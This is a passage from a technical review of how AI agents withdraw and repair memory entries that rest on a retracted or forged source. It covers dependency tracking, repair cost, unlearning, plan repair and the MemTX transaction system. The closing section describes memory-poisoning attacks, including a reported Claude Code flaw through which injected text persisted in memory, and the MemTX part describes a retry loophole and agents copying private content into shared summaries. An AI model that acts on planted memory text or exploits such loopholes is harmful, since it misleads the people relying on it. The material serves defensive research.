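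StateGraph can also withdraw an entry without following an edge, if the model directly identifies the entry as affected by the new information. With edge-following switched off, it still scored 71.2 at one step but only 17.9 at three or more. The edges therefore made the most difference on long chains, where the affected entry has little obvious connection to the new information.

All these figures come from 50 cases, with 10 to 15 at each depth. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and did not record how many times they ran each system. The human annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the "true" edges are open to dispute. The same model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, proposed the edges, judged them and searched for other support. If it wrongly treats a certificate as irrelevant to whether a supplier is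 acceptable, it may repeat that mistake at every stage.

### Waiting until someone uses the entry

*TRACE*, from September 2026, checks for broken premises only when an agent is about to rely on an old note. In its tests, an agent leaves a team, four others change the shared plans, and the agent returns with its earlier notes. The first step searches the events the agent missed for any that might have broken a premise of each note. This search is deliberately broad, so a second step decides whether each flagged event rules out using the note for the current task. TRACE also checks the note's date, source and relevance, and whether the agent has permission to use it. If the remaining notes don't cover the agent's open duties, the agent starts over or stops.

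On STALE's knock-on scenarios, TRACE answered 52.3%, 88.8% and 54.4% of questions correctly with three models. The best of five simpler methods scored 30.0%, 70.3% and 26.9%. Removing TRACE's search for broken premises lowered the 52.3% score by 25.8 percentage points. On a subset of the scenarios, TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the less token-intensive methods but a quarter as many as CUPMem, which was more accurate. TRACE gave no consistent improvement on another benchmark, where new information explicitly replaced old facts.

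Waiting lets the agent ask a specific question. On the day of the order, the clinic's agent would ask whether anything since the plan was made rules out "send the order on Monday". But the longer it waits, the more news it has to search. Between the shortest and longest absences in the subset, TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 43.3% and its token use doubled. The model also has to work out how a forged web page affects Monday's order, which is hard if the memory no longer shows what the plan was based on. A log of past prompts would help, because the agent could limit its questions to entries it wrote while W, or something derived from W, was in its prompt.

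### Exact propagation over uncertain edges

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates finding the dependencies between claims from following them. A language model translates each turn of a conversation into operations such as observing, supporting or revising a claim. An ordinary program then updates a map of what each claim rests on. When a claim fails, the program uses the map to list everything that depends on it, without calling a model.

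He and colleagues prove that this list contains exactly the claims with a recorded path to the failed one. In 64 test cases with the true dependencies supplied, the program found the right set every time, while following the edges for a single step found it in only 13. A retraction query took less than a microsecond after 2,000 turns. However, a claim on the list may still have support. The map stores each assertion of a claim separately, so if c rests on the assertion of a that came from W, the program will list c when W fails, even if another assertion of a rests on R.

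The proof also holds whether or not the interpreter's map is correct. On a benchmark of logical puzzles with plainly worded edits, GPT-4o as interpreter registered 4,355 of the 4,361 removals that affected a conclusion. Natural conversation was harder. The researchers wrote a 13-turn discussion in which engineers traced a software failure and changed their minds about its cause. Even with definitions and a summary of the current map, the best interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, assigned exactly the right operations to 63% of the turns. On the four turns where a claim's standing or the participants' awareness changed, it was exactly right only 30% of the time.

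The system also improved final answers much more when it received updates in structured form. With such updates, it correctly answered 64% to 74% of questions that combined several facts from a list of numbered statements, compared with 4% to 13% for ordinary retrieval. On long open-ended conversations, where the interpreter had to extract everything from raw text, the average score on questions involving a revised premise rose only from 0.202 to 0.249. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extraction. But the program follows recorded edges exactly in both settings, and that alone is not enough to make an agent reliable in ordinary conversation.

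## Which withdrawn entries can be rebuilt, and at what cost?

Suppose the clinic's agent has summarized the pump market from ten sources, and one of them turns out to be a forgery. If the agent withdraws the summary without replacing it, the clinic also loses the information from the other nine. At the 2% yearly failure rate used in the earlier example, a summary of ten sources has an 18% chance of losing at least one within a year. The agent can usually write a new summary from the remaining nine, but this takes model calls. Some entries aren't worth those calls, and others have too little surviving evidence to rebuild.

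### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

MemoRepair is the remedy that Zhao and colleagues proposed for the failures they found in six existing memory systems. It stores an influence edge wherever the agent used one entry to produce another. When someone deletes or corrects a source, or a tool's interface changes, MemoRepair goes through five steps:

1. It withdraws the failed source and all its descendants before repairing anything.
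2. It picks a repair method for each descendant. It can rerun a calculation, have a model rewrite a summary or procedure from the surviving evidence, or retrain a skill that the agent holds in model weights. If too little evidence survives, it gives the entry up.
3. It selects the entries that are worth rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds them in order, starting with those that others need.
5. It tests each new version, and releases it only if it passes and every rebuilt entry it draws on has passed too.

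Withdrawing everything at the start keeps the agent from acting on a bad entry while repairs are under way. When Zhao and colleagues skipped this step, repair took about half as long, but every affected entry stayed available until the end.

The step can also repeat reasoning unnecessarily. If the registry R still lists Alder, a JTMS restores a, c, d and p by relabelling them, with no new reasoning. MemoRepair's edges, like Kumiho's, don't show whether a needs both W and R or only one, so MemoRepair has to rebuild a from R, then c from the new a, and so on up to the plan. The clinic can still get its pumps, but only after several model calls to reach conclusions it already had.

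The tests depend on the kind of entry. MemoRepair replays a recalculated result, checks the format of a rewritten summary and its effect on earlier tasks, and runs a procedure in a sandbox. Partial testing is risky because format checks alone had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and task checks alone had one of 29.8%. The full set of tests can still miss problems that nobody thought to test for.

### Choosing what to rebuild

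Each entry i that MemoRepair could rebuild has a value vᵢ and a cost kᵢ. A number λ sets how much value a unit of cost must bring in, and the program selects the entries that maximise

total = Σ (vᵢ − λkᵢ)

It may select an entry only if it also selects every withdrawn entry that the rebuild needs.

Suppose the agent has already restored a from the registry. Still withdrawn are c (Alder is acceptable), d (Alder is the best choice) and the agent's own note N, "Alder passed our acceptance check". Both d and N need c. With λ at 0.3, the setting in Zhao and colleagues' main tests, the figures might be:

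| Entry | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| d | 5 | 3 | 4.1 |
| N | 1 | 6 | −0.8 |

On its own, c isn't worth rebuilding, but d can't be rebuilt without it, and rebuilding both gives a total of 3.6. Adding the note N would lower the total to 2.8, so the agent rebuilds only c and d. It would rebuild all three if λ were below 1/6, and none if λ were above 0.75.

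Comparing every combination works for three entries but not for fifty. Zhao and colleagues use a known shortcut that turns the choice into a minimum cut, which standard algorithms find quickly. Picture a network of pipes between a start and an end:

- A pipe runs from the start to each entry with a positive figure, and its capacity is that figure (4.1 for d).
- A pipe runs from each entry with a negative figure to the end, and its capacity is the shortfall (0.5 for c, 0.8 for N).
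- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each entry to whatever it needs (from d to c, and from N to c).

The program finds the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the start from the end. Here it cuts the pipe from c to the end, which has a capacity of 0.5. The agent should then rebuild d and c, the entries still reachable from the start. Cutting the pipe from the start to d would also separate the two ends, but that pipe has a capacity of 4.1, and cutting it means rebuilding nothing. The unlimited pipes rule out any selection that includes d but omits c. The capacity of a cut is the value the agent passes up plus the losses it accepts, so the smallest cut gives the best total, 4.1 − 0.5 = 3.6.

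A fixed budget would turn this into a harder problem, a knapsack problem with prerequisites, for which no known method is always both fast and exact. Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that picks entries by their ratio of value to cost. In all six comparisons, it restored fewer entries than the minimum cut did, at a higher cost.

### How much comes back

With complete edges, MemoRepair left no affected entries available, whereas the six existing memory systems left most of them available. MemoRepair's result follows from its design, and a program that withdrew everything and rebuilt nothing would achieve the same. The figures for rebuilding are a better test, but they leave out entries that MemoRepair had given up on in advance.

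| Benchmark and event | Restored when trying everything | Restored by MemoRepair | Cost relative to trying everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, interface change | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, interface change | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

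MemoRepair thus achieved 91.1% to 94.3% of the possible repairs for 57% to 76% of the cost. But more than half of the entries stayed withdrawn even when the program attempted every repair. Deletions were the hardest case because, unlike corrections, they supply no replacement to work from. They were especially hard in MemoryArena, where most records and final answers need the deleted source as an input.

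The repairs' benefit to an agent doing its job is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report a task score, but they calculate it from the number of entries that a task has lost or still uses in outdated form, so a higher score doesn't show that an agent would finish more tasks.

The protection also depends on having nearly every edge. With 1% of the edges missing, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed available, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. Tether's agent published only 5.8% of the failing objects downstream when 5% of its edges were missing. Longer chains would explain the difference, since most chains in Tether's tests were only a few steps long. If a single path of 19 edges links an entry to the failed source, the retraction fails to reach the entry 17% of the time when 1% of edges are missing and 62% of the time when 5% are.

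### Why an entry has to wait for its parents

MemoRepair holds back a new version until everything it draws on has passed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, show what can go wrong without such a rule. In a clinic version of their example, one memory entry states that Alder is certified, and a second states that the clinic needs another supplier. The clinic needs one exactly when Alder is not certified. Alder has lost its certificate, so the first entry is wrong and the second is right. A model then proposes to keep the first entry and change the second to "no other supplier needed". This change passes a check of that one step because the new text agrees with the first entry, but it leaves the memory with two errors instead of one.

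Under the rule that Lin and colleagues call ancestral acceptance, the agent accepts a proposed entry only if that entry and every derived entry it depends on pass their own checks. Here the claim that Alder is certified fails its check against the current sources, so the agent also rejects the change to the second entry.

Lin and colleagues prove that a revision under this rule never makes a correct entry wrong. Accepted entries that rest only on sources must be correct, so accepted entries that rest on those must be correct too, and so on up the chain. The proof assumes that the recorded dependencies are complete and free of loops, that the sources stay fixed during the revision, and that an entry with correct parents can pass its check only if it is correct itself. Checking only that a price is a number, for example, would not meet this last condition.

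Real checks sometimes pass a bad entry. The chance that this damages a given entry is at most the sum of the error rates of the checks on that entry and on everything it rests on. The plan p rests on a, b, c and d, so its risk depends on five checks. If each check wrongly passes a bad entry at most 1% of the time, the risk to p is at most 5%, even if the errors tend to occur together.

Ancestral acceptance can also block good updates. Lin and colleagues replayed 244 revisions that two models had proposed for small project workspaces. Accepting all 130 from DeepSeek Flash would have introduced new errors in 13 cases. Ancestral acceptance and an all-or-nothing rule both introduced none, but ancestral acceptance improved the memory in 67 cases and the all-or-nothing rule in 48. The 114 revisions from GLM-5.3-Flash introduced no new errors under any rule, but ancestral acceptance blocked some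 correct updates and raised the average share of wrong entries from 1.3% to 1.8%.

A second result is that the agent has to reopen the descendants of every source that has just changed, plus any entry still failing its check from an earlier round and that entry's descendants. If the agent edits only these, everything else stays valid. So an agent that ran out of time before repairing d would return to it at the next change, even if that change had nothing to do with pumps.

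This result also requires a complete set of dependency edges. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a model recovered 414 of 426 dependencies. The 12 it missed were all in one of the six workspaces, and without them no revision could reach two outdated entries there. Keeping old failures in memory let GLM finish the same repairs in 36 calls instead of 39, but DeepSeek ended with more errors because it adjusted later entries to fit an earlier one that was still wrong.

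### When the model gets the new value wrong

In a follow-up experiment by Lin and colleagues, a program that ran the workspaces' rules directly made every entry correct without calling a model. The clinic's agent has no such rules for most of what it stores, so its language model has to work out the new values. MemShift, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, shows how often this fails.

The benchmark simulates a year of one person's emails, calendar, tasks and other records, from which a memory derives 48 values. Most are plain facts, such as the person's employer. Six depend on the person's own definitions. An "important contact", for example, might be anyone the person has had at least a certain number of one-off meetings with in recent weeks. The researchers then revised or deleted records, changed a definition, or replaced the model that writes the memory.

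Their reference memory detects such changes by keeping a key beside each value. The key records how many times each of the value's sources has changed, the version of the definition, and the name of the model that wrote the value. If any part no longer matches, the memory derives the value again. This catches changes that don't appear in any new text. For instance, if the clinic moved its agent to another model, nothing in memory would contradict c, but the key would no longer match.

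Xu and colleagues separate noticing a change from repairing the value:

accuracy on changed values = (1 − m)r + ma

Here m is the share of changes the memory missed, r is its accuracy on the values it derived again, and a is its accuracy on the rest. A key lowers m, which helps only if r is higher than a. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the memory gave these shares of correct answers for definition-based values that had changed after a redefinition:

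| | Model works out the value | Program computes it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| No key | 7.5% | 61.8% |
| Key | 6.7% | 100% |

The key detected nearly every change, but it made no real difference when the model did the repairs. None of the four open-weight models in the study re-derived more than a quarter of the changed definition-based values correctly. More evidence didn't help Qwen, which got 7.1% right when it could read every relevant record. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right with every record and 50.0% with a selection, though re-deriving a single value could take over 44,000 tokens. Having the model write a small program for each definition closed much of the gap, even with Qwen, but the programs sometimes returned values from records that no longer existed.

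The purchasing agent's conclusion d is similar, because finding the "best choice" means comparing many suppliers' prices under a rule. The agent would do better to store the rule as a program and rerun it than to have the model reread the price lists.

The key's coverage also matters. At least one record arrived in every source between checks, so a key that counted changes to whole sources also marked over 99% of the unchanged values as outdated. That amounts to rebuilding the whole memory each time. A narrower key, covering only the records the model had cited and others in the same threads or groups, missed 16.9% of the changed values after records were revised and 32.4% after a redefinition. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant later. For example, a key built from the agent's citations for d would not register a new supplier entering the market.

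### Keeping the old text

PACMI, by Wang and colleagues, never deletes or rewrites an outdated entry, because it can still help answer questions about the past. Instead, PACMI gives each entry one of four states. When new evidence replaces an entry, PACMI marks that entry "superseded", the claims it supports "needs verification", and decisions that used those claims "historical only". Everything else stays "active". PACMI favours active entries in searches about the present, and superseded and historical ones in searches about the past.

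PACMI made no mistakes on the 100 test questions about the past. A memory whose entries a model rewrote in place answered only 42 correctly. In one case the model had changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist, so the memory no longer contained the earlier profession. Across all 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29.

The contribution of following the edges is less clear. The test data supplied the edges, and switching the cascade off raised errors only from 3 to 11, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.057). Each case had six old memories, and the answering model usually received most of them along with the new evidence, so it could often infer the answer without the cascade. Removing a separate check for questions that assume something outdated had a larger effect, reducing accuracy on those questions from 97% to 50%.

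Marking entries takes far less work than rebuilding them, but it protects less than withdrawing them. About a third of the entries that PACMI fetched for questions about the present were outdated or affected, so protection depended on the model following their labels. A forged source needs stricter treatment. Page W can explain why the agent ordered from Alder in May, but it isn't evidence that Alder was certified then. PACMI's code includes a fifth state that hides an entry from every search, which would suit a forgery, but the benchmark never uses it.

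### What remains in the model's weights

Repairing the memory store does not change a model that has already trained on the retracted source. Zhao and colleagues tested this case with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. The adapter had been trained on ToolBench data to use tools. To remove the retracted content, they used LUNE, which trains the adapter further on negative examples.

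| What they repaired | Actions using invalidated information | Retracted content suppressed in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 8.7% |
| The store | 0% | 12.5% |
| The adapter | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Each repair fixed only the part it was applied to. Retraining the adapter without the retracted content suppressed 91.8% of that content but took 8.4 times as much computing time as LUNE. Retraining may be practical for an adapter, but it isn't practical to retrain a whole language model because one web page was forged.

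Even retraining doesn't guarantee that a model will forget a claim, because other data may support it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that researchers often confuse. Untraining should produce a model like one that was never trained on particular examples, and unlearning extends this to every example of the idea behind them. If the training data included both W and the registry, untraining W may leave a model that still outputs that Alder's pumps are certified. Unlearning the certificate would also remove what the model learned from the registry. In belief revision, this is the difference between giving up "W is reliable" and giving up a.

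A retraction therefore calls for untraining, which may require no change to the model when many other documents make the same claim. But the developers need to keep a list of what they have retracted. If sources W and R both support a claim, removing either one changes little while the other remains, as in leave-one-out attribution. If the developers judge each removal against the original data, they may leave the model unchanged both times, even though both sources have been retracted.

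Work on unlearning often aims for the opposite, making a fact impossible to recover. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model made to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still work it out from who their parents are. Their method searches for chains of facts that allow this and uses a minimum cut to choose a low-cost set of facts whose removal breaks every chain. Removing those facts may be justified for private information, but after a retraction it would destroy sound knowledge, since nobody has discredited the facts about the parents.

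The experiments also show how much damage removal can do. With one training method on a Gemma model, removing only the target facts scored 0.552 on a scale where 1 means every supporting chain is broken. Removing all the supporting facts scored 1.000, but the model then failed every question on a reasoning test. The minimum cut scored 0.690 and left 90.5% of answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Results were weaker when the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter on a Qwen model. The best of five methods reached 0.789, while reasoning accuracy fell from 90.0% to 62.2%. Some apparent forgetting may also be superficial. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing it, so a reworded question brings it back.

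Knowledge editing replaces a fact in the weights instead of removing it, so facts that depend on the old one may also need to change. If an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team should change but the athlete's nationality should not, as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains. Weights contain no dependency edges that a program could follow to tell these facts apart. In a small test in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), two models scored only 33% and 50% on the logical consequences of edits they had accepted, over nine and eight edits respectively. An edit can also alter seemingly unrelated facts because the model's internal representations of them are similar, according to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026).

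## What happens to plans and actions that rested on a withdrawn belief?

A plan is an entry in memory, so the clinic's agent can withdraw it like any other, but some of its steps may already have had effects outside memory. To decide how to handle those steps, the agent needs to know what each one relied on and what it was for.

### Plans that carry their reasons

Robot researchers built such a record in the early 1970s. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes two programs that controlled a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, STRIPS and PLANEX. STRIPS planned a sequence of actions, proved that each action's preconditions would hold when its turn came, and saved the facts used in each proof. PLANEX used those facts to supervise the robot as it acted.

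The programs stored the plan as a triangle table, which shows where each step gets what it needs. Suppose the clinic's plan p has three steps, and the goal is to have acceptable pumps on order:

| | From memory | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the money | The clinic needs pumps | | | |
| 2. Open an account with Alder | d (Alder is the best choice) | | | |
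| 3. Send the order | d | Money is reserved | Account is open | |
| Goal | c (Alder is acceptable) | | | Order is placed |

Before each action, PLANEX looks for the latest point from which the rest of the plan can succeed. It checks the goal row first and stops if everything there holds. If not, in a three-step plan, it checks whether the robot could start at step 3, then step 2, then step 1. Starting at step 3 requires everything that step 3 and the goal need, except what step 3 will supply. If no starting point works, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

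This lets the robot skip steps or repeat them. Fikes and colleagues imagined a robot that has to push a box to a window and climb onto the box. It finds another box already under the window, so PLANEX continues the plan with that one.

If c loses its support, d does too, and no starting point in the pump table works. PLANEX would then request a new plan, even if the order had already gone out, because c is in the goal row. If the clinic had stated its goal as "pumps are on order", PLANEX would have treated the job as finished and stopped once the order went out, even if c later lost its support.

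Planning programs that came later recorded the same information in smaller pieces. McAllester and Rosenblitt (1991), in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, give a simple algorithm based on an earlier planner, Austin Tate's NONLIN. Planners of this kind fix the order of two steps only when it matters, and they store causal links. A causal link names a supplier, a condition and the step that needs the condition. If some other step could make the condition false in between, the planner moves that step before the supplier or after the step that needs the condition. The pump plan has five links:

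- the clinic's request → "the clinic needs pumps" → reserve the money
- d → "Alder is the best choice" → open the account
- d → "Alder is the best choice" → send the order
- reserve the money → "money is reserved" → send the order
- open the account → "account is open" → send the order

When c is withdrawn, d goes too and the two links from d fail, so opening the account and sending the order are no longer justified. Reserving the money can stay, because the clinic still needs pumps.

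The agent should also follow the links forwards to see what each remaining step is for. The money was for an order to Alder, and it is worth keeping in reserve only because another maker will need paying too. If the plan had included buying tubing that fits only Alder's pumps, the agent might still be able to buy it but would have no reason to.

### Checking the reasons before acting

Causal links record what each step of a plan needs, and justifications record why the agent believes those needs are met. Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, propose keeping both in one system, so that when a belief changes, the system can find the parts of a plan that depend on it. This was one of the original motivations for truth maintenance.

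Doyle and Wellman don't want the system to update every plan after every change. In their example, a manufacturer ships parts from San Diego to Los Angeles and then flies them to Detroit. If a delay means the parts will come from San Francisco instead, nobody has to warn Los Angeles, as long as the right shipping orders travel with the parts. The choice of city might change several times, and each warning would waste effort. Doyle and Wellman suggest that the part of the system using a result should recheck the result's support just before use, and only if acting without support is risky enough. The clinic's agent might skip the check before clearing a storeroom shelf but should do it before sending the order.

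An agent can fetch the latest entries and still act on an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes an agent that derives a plan from the third version of a requirement, which someone then revises. Another agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, sees that both are current, and follows the plan to ship an order. Agents can detect this fault only if the plan links to the exact version of the requirement it came from.

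### Three stages of an order

If the agent has not begun the plan, a retraction is easy to handle. The agent withdraws p, or keeps it if d still has support. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* applies the verdict on each plan to its actions, so an action stays unchanged if its plan has independent support. With the registry R intact, the order to Alder stands, whether or not it has been sent.

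Without R, the agent has to look at what it has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by how far an agent can undo them. Applied to the clinic, their four classes look like this:

| Action already taken | Class | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the price list | Changes nothing outside the agent | Nothing to undo |
| Marked Alder as the preferred supplier | Reversible | Remove the mark |
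| Sent the order | Compensable | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Paid, and the payment has settled | Irreversible | Record it and tell the clinic |

The clinic can lower the cost of undoing an action only before the agent takes it, for example by choosing a supplier that allows free cancellation or by having the agent pay last. Once the agent has acted, a better model can't reduce that cost.

Zhai and colleagues also built a program for when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes that action and everything after it, and plans again from there. In 1,008 test runs with DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. But the program also undoes later actions that the change doesn't affect, a weakness Stallman and Sussman found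 in backtracking by time. If the agent had booked a refrigerator repair after ordering the pumps, canceling the order would cancel the repair too. The researchers prove that their rule picks the best single cut-off point, but an agent with causal links doesn't need one and could leave the repair alone.

Cancelling an order is also more complicated than relabelling a belief. According to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), a compensation, such as a cancellation, is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies, and it can fail. The agent may not know whether there is an order to cancel, since an error message from Alder's website doesn't prove that the order never arrived.

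A withdrawn belief should not always lead to a cancellation. If the clinic can cancel free of charge until Friday and the certifying body can be reached by phone, the agent should ask about the certificate before it cancels.

Even when an action can't be reversed, a record of its reasons shows the clinic which past decisions to review. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, recommends that every action carry a pointer to the entries that justified it. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back decisions that relied on stored information, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. The survey's searches deliberately favoured such topics, so the way it chose works probably doesn't explain the shortage.

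### MemTX: a note is not yet a belief

*MemTX*, from July 2026, connects memory to action more fully than the systems it was compared with. It is software that sits between agents and their shared memory, based on the idea that writing something down and accepting it as a basis for action should be separate events. In most memories, whatever one agent writes is immediately available for another to act on.

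A record in MemTX moves from raw to tentative, validated, committed and finally action-safe. It can also be quarantined for failing a check, superseded by a newer value, or permanently revoked. A quarantined record may be reconsidered. Each record has a type, a source with a level of authority, the writer's confidence, a validity period, a list of who may read it, and links to the records it came from.

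Agents write in transactions, a method borrowed from databases. When an agent opens a transaction, MemTX takes a snapshot of the records visible to it. The agent's new records stay tentative until it asks to commit them, and each then has to pass four checks:

1. **Evidence.** The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of 0.9 or more.
2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the record's period of validity.
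3. **Conflict.** If another agent has committed a rival value since the snapshot, MemTX rejects the new record as out of date. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This check also rejects records derived from a revoked parent, and records that would publish private content more widely.
4. **Stable ancestry.** None of the records it descends from may have a revocation pending.

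A record that passes becomes committed, but it becomes action-safe only if the transaction is at the highest of four risk levels, which is meant for tasks with effects outside the system. The software around the agent sets this level, so a compromised agent can't lower it.

The forged page W could pass all four checks on the day the agent reads it, because the checks mainly catch writes that contradict something already in memory, and nothing there contradicts W yet. The agent therefore has to rely on what MemTX does later.

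### The gate and the repair

Before any irreversible call, such as a refund or an outgoing email, MemTX runs a gate that blocks the call if any tentative record exists outside the transaction's snapshot, including the agent's own uncommitted notes. At the highest risk level, the gate also requires at least one action-safe record in the snapshot. The agent gets the reason for a blocked call and can retry after committing or dropping the notes.

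Neither condition depends on the particular beliefs behind the action, so an unrelated draft by another agent can hold up the pump order. Now suppose the purchasing agent has read d, and d is revoked before the agent places the order. If no tentative records remain, the ordinary gate lets the order through, even though the plan in the agent's context window has lost its support. A check on the plan's exact parents, as in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, would catch this.

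When someone revokes a committed record, or a transaction aborts, MemTX follows the links to all descendants and treats each according to its type:

| Type of descendant | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until the agent rebuilds it |
| Reversible action | Records that it needs compensating |
| Irreversible action | Records it as a leaked effect |

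"Compensated" here means that MemTX has logged an obligation, which somebody still has to carry out. Tool classifications are also fixed in advance, so MemTX can't represent an order that becomes impossible to cancel once the pumps have shipped.

Like MemoRepair, MemTX has no rule for alternative support, so revoking W also revokes a, c and d when the registry is intact. Since revocation is final, the agent has to write the same conclusions again as new records.

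### What the exhaustive check covers

MemTX is meant to maintain two invariants. First, an irreversible call goes ahead if and only if the gate's conditions hold. Second, after any retraction, no descendant of the retracted record remains active, and every descendant that is an action has an entry marking it as compensated or leaked.

The researchers tested the working program with 10,000 random sequences of operations, covering all the risk levels and record types. They also exhaustively searched a small version with four records, three simultaneous transactions, two risk levels, two record types and sequences of up to ten operations. The search covered 5,530,160 distinct states and found no violations. Checking a related property had exposed a bug in which an aborted transaction failed to set off the cascade, and the researchers kept that case as a test.

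This is good evidence that the program follows its own rules, at least on small stores. It doesn't prove the same for stores of any size, or show whether the rules are sufficient. The first invariant can hold while an action rests on a false belief, because any action-safe record satisfies the stronger gate, even one about something else. The second covers only recorded links and bookkeeping, so it can hold while a cancelled order is still on its way. In the pump example with R intact, the second invariant requires over-withdrawal.

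### Results on five models

The researchers wrote 90 short cases covering six kinds of failure, such as a false tool result that ends up in a customer's profile, or an outdated value that arrives after its correction. Sixty are traps, and the other 30 are legitimate tasks, so a system can't score well by refusing everything. Another 56 cases, 40 of them traps, combine several failures.

They compared MemTX with eight alternatives. Five were their own versions of published systems, and three were versions with one feature of MemTX added. The strongest alternative overall was based on *Cordon* (2026), with cascading revocation added. *Cordon* separates local changes that a program can roll back from external effects that it must delay, audit or compensate for.

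The last two columns below come from a separate test of 24 refund episodes and show the share in which the agent took an irreversible action based on a wrong value.

| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: Cordon + revocation | 56 cases: MemTX | 56 cases: Cordon + revocation | Harm: MemTX | Harm: Cordon + revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.956 | 0.822 | 0.875 | 0.679 | 0 | 0.250 |
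| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.811 | 0.678 | 0.518 | 0.393 | 0 | 0.167 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.732 | 0 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.922 | 0.811 | 0.911 | 0.679 | 0 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.929 | 0.768 | 0 | 0.250 |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five models, the Cordon variant solved two more of the 90 cases than MemTX, a statistical tie. MemTX was clearly ahead on the harder cases, solving every one that the variant solved and nine more. MemTX also completed all 24 refund episodes with GPT-5.5, while the variant completed half. A better model therefore did not make up for the missing protections, at least on these tests.

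The cases favour MemTX to some extent, because its designers wrote them around the failures it was built to prevent. For each component, the harder set includes at least one kind of trap that a system can't handle without it. The scores show that the components work, but not how often a deployed agent would encounter such traps. Agents with MemTX used up to 14% more tokens than those with the alternatives.

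On the 90 cases, removing just the conflict check, just the inheritance of privacy restrictions or just the cascade lowered performance by about eleven percentage points. Replacing repair by type with plain revocation of every descendant changed no score. Unlike plain revocation, repair by type lists the actions that need compensating or have leaked. No score measured this list, but the clinic would need it to cancel its order.

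The researchers ran the language models only at lower risk levels, so the main results don't test the stronger gate. When they forced every transaction to the highest risk level and the store held no action-safe records yet, MemTX lost 13 to 17 of the 56 harder cases, mostly because agents could no longer see records they needed. Once the store had matured, the four better-performing models lost almost no cases.

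### Copying without saying so

All nine systems failed, with every model and in every case, on one kind of trap, in which an agent copies private content into a shared summary and then acts on it. MemTX can stop the summary from being committed if the agent declares the private record as the summary's parent. GPT-5.5 copied the content without declaring a parent, so MemTX had no parent record to check.

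The same omission would make a retraction fail. If the purchasing agent copies "Alder's pumps are certified" from W into a shared list of suppliers without recording W as the source, revoking W leaves the list unchanged. The second invariant still holds, because the list is not a recorded descendant of W. Logging everything in the prompt as a parent would link the list to W but would also add false links, which may be worthwhile before an irreversible action.

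Another kind of trap succeeded because agents retry. Suppose the purchasing agent opens a transaction and prepares to write that Alder is certified, based on W. Meanwhile, a second agent commits a letter from the certifying body saying that Alder isn't certified. MemTX rejects the first agent's record because the letter arrived after that agent's snapshot. The first agent then opens a new transaction and submits the same record. The new snapshot includes the letter, so the record no longer counts as late, and MemTX compares authority instead. If W ranks above the letter, the forged claim replaces the correct one.

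With three of the five models, this loophole let through every outdated value in these cases, whichever memory system the agent used. MemTX with GPT-5.5 was an exception and blocked them all. The loophole did not show up in the overall task scores. A retry gets through because MemTX dates the record by when the transaction opened. If it used the time when the agent read W, the retry would be as late as the first attempt.

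## Does tracking help when memory has been poisoned?

So far W has been a page that turned out to be worthless. Whoever wrote it may also have meant it to enter an agent's memory and influence what the agent does later. In such an attack, the agent reads hostile text during ordinary work, stores it, often in its own words, and acts on the stored entry in a later session. The attacker needs no access to the memory and doesn't have to be active when the agent acts.

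### How hostile text becomes the agent's own

*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the security organisation OWASP, describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Approving a routine software installation could let text into the assistant's memory, where it survived restarts and influenced work on other projects. Anthropic closed this route by removing users' memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions to which a model gives a lot of weight.

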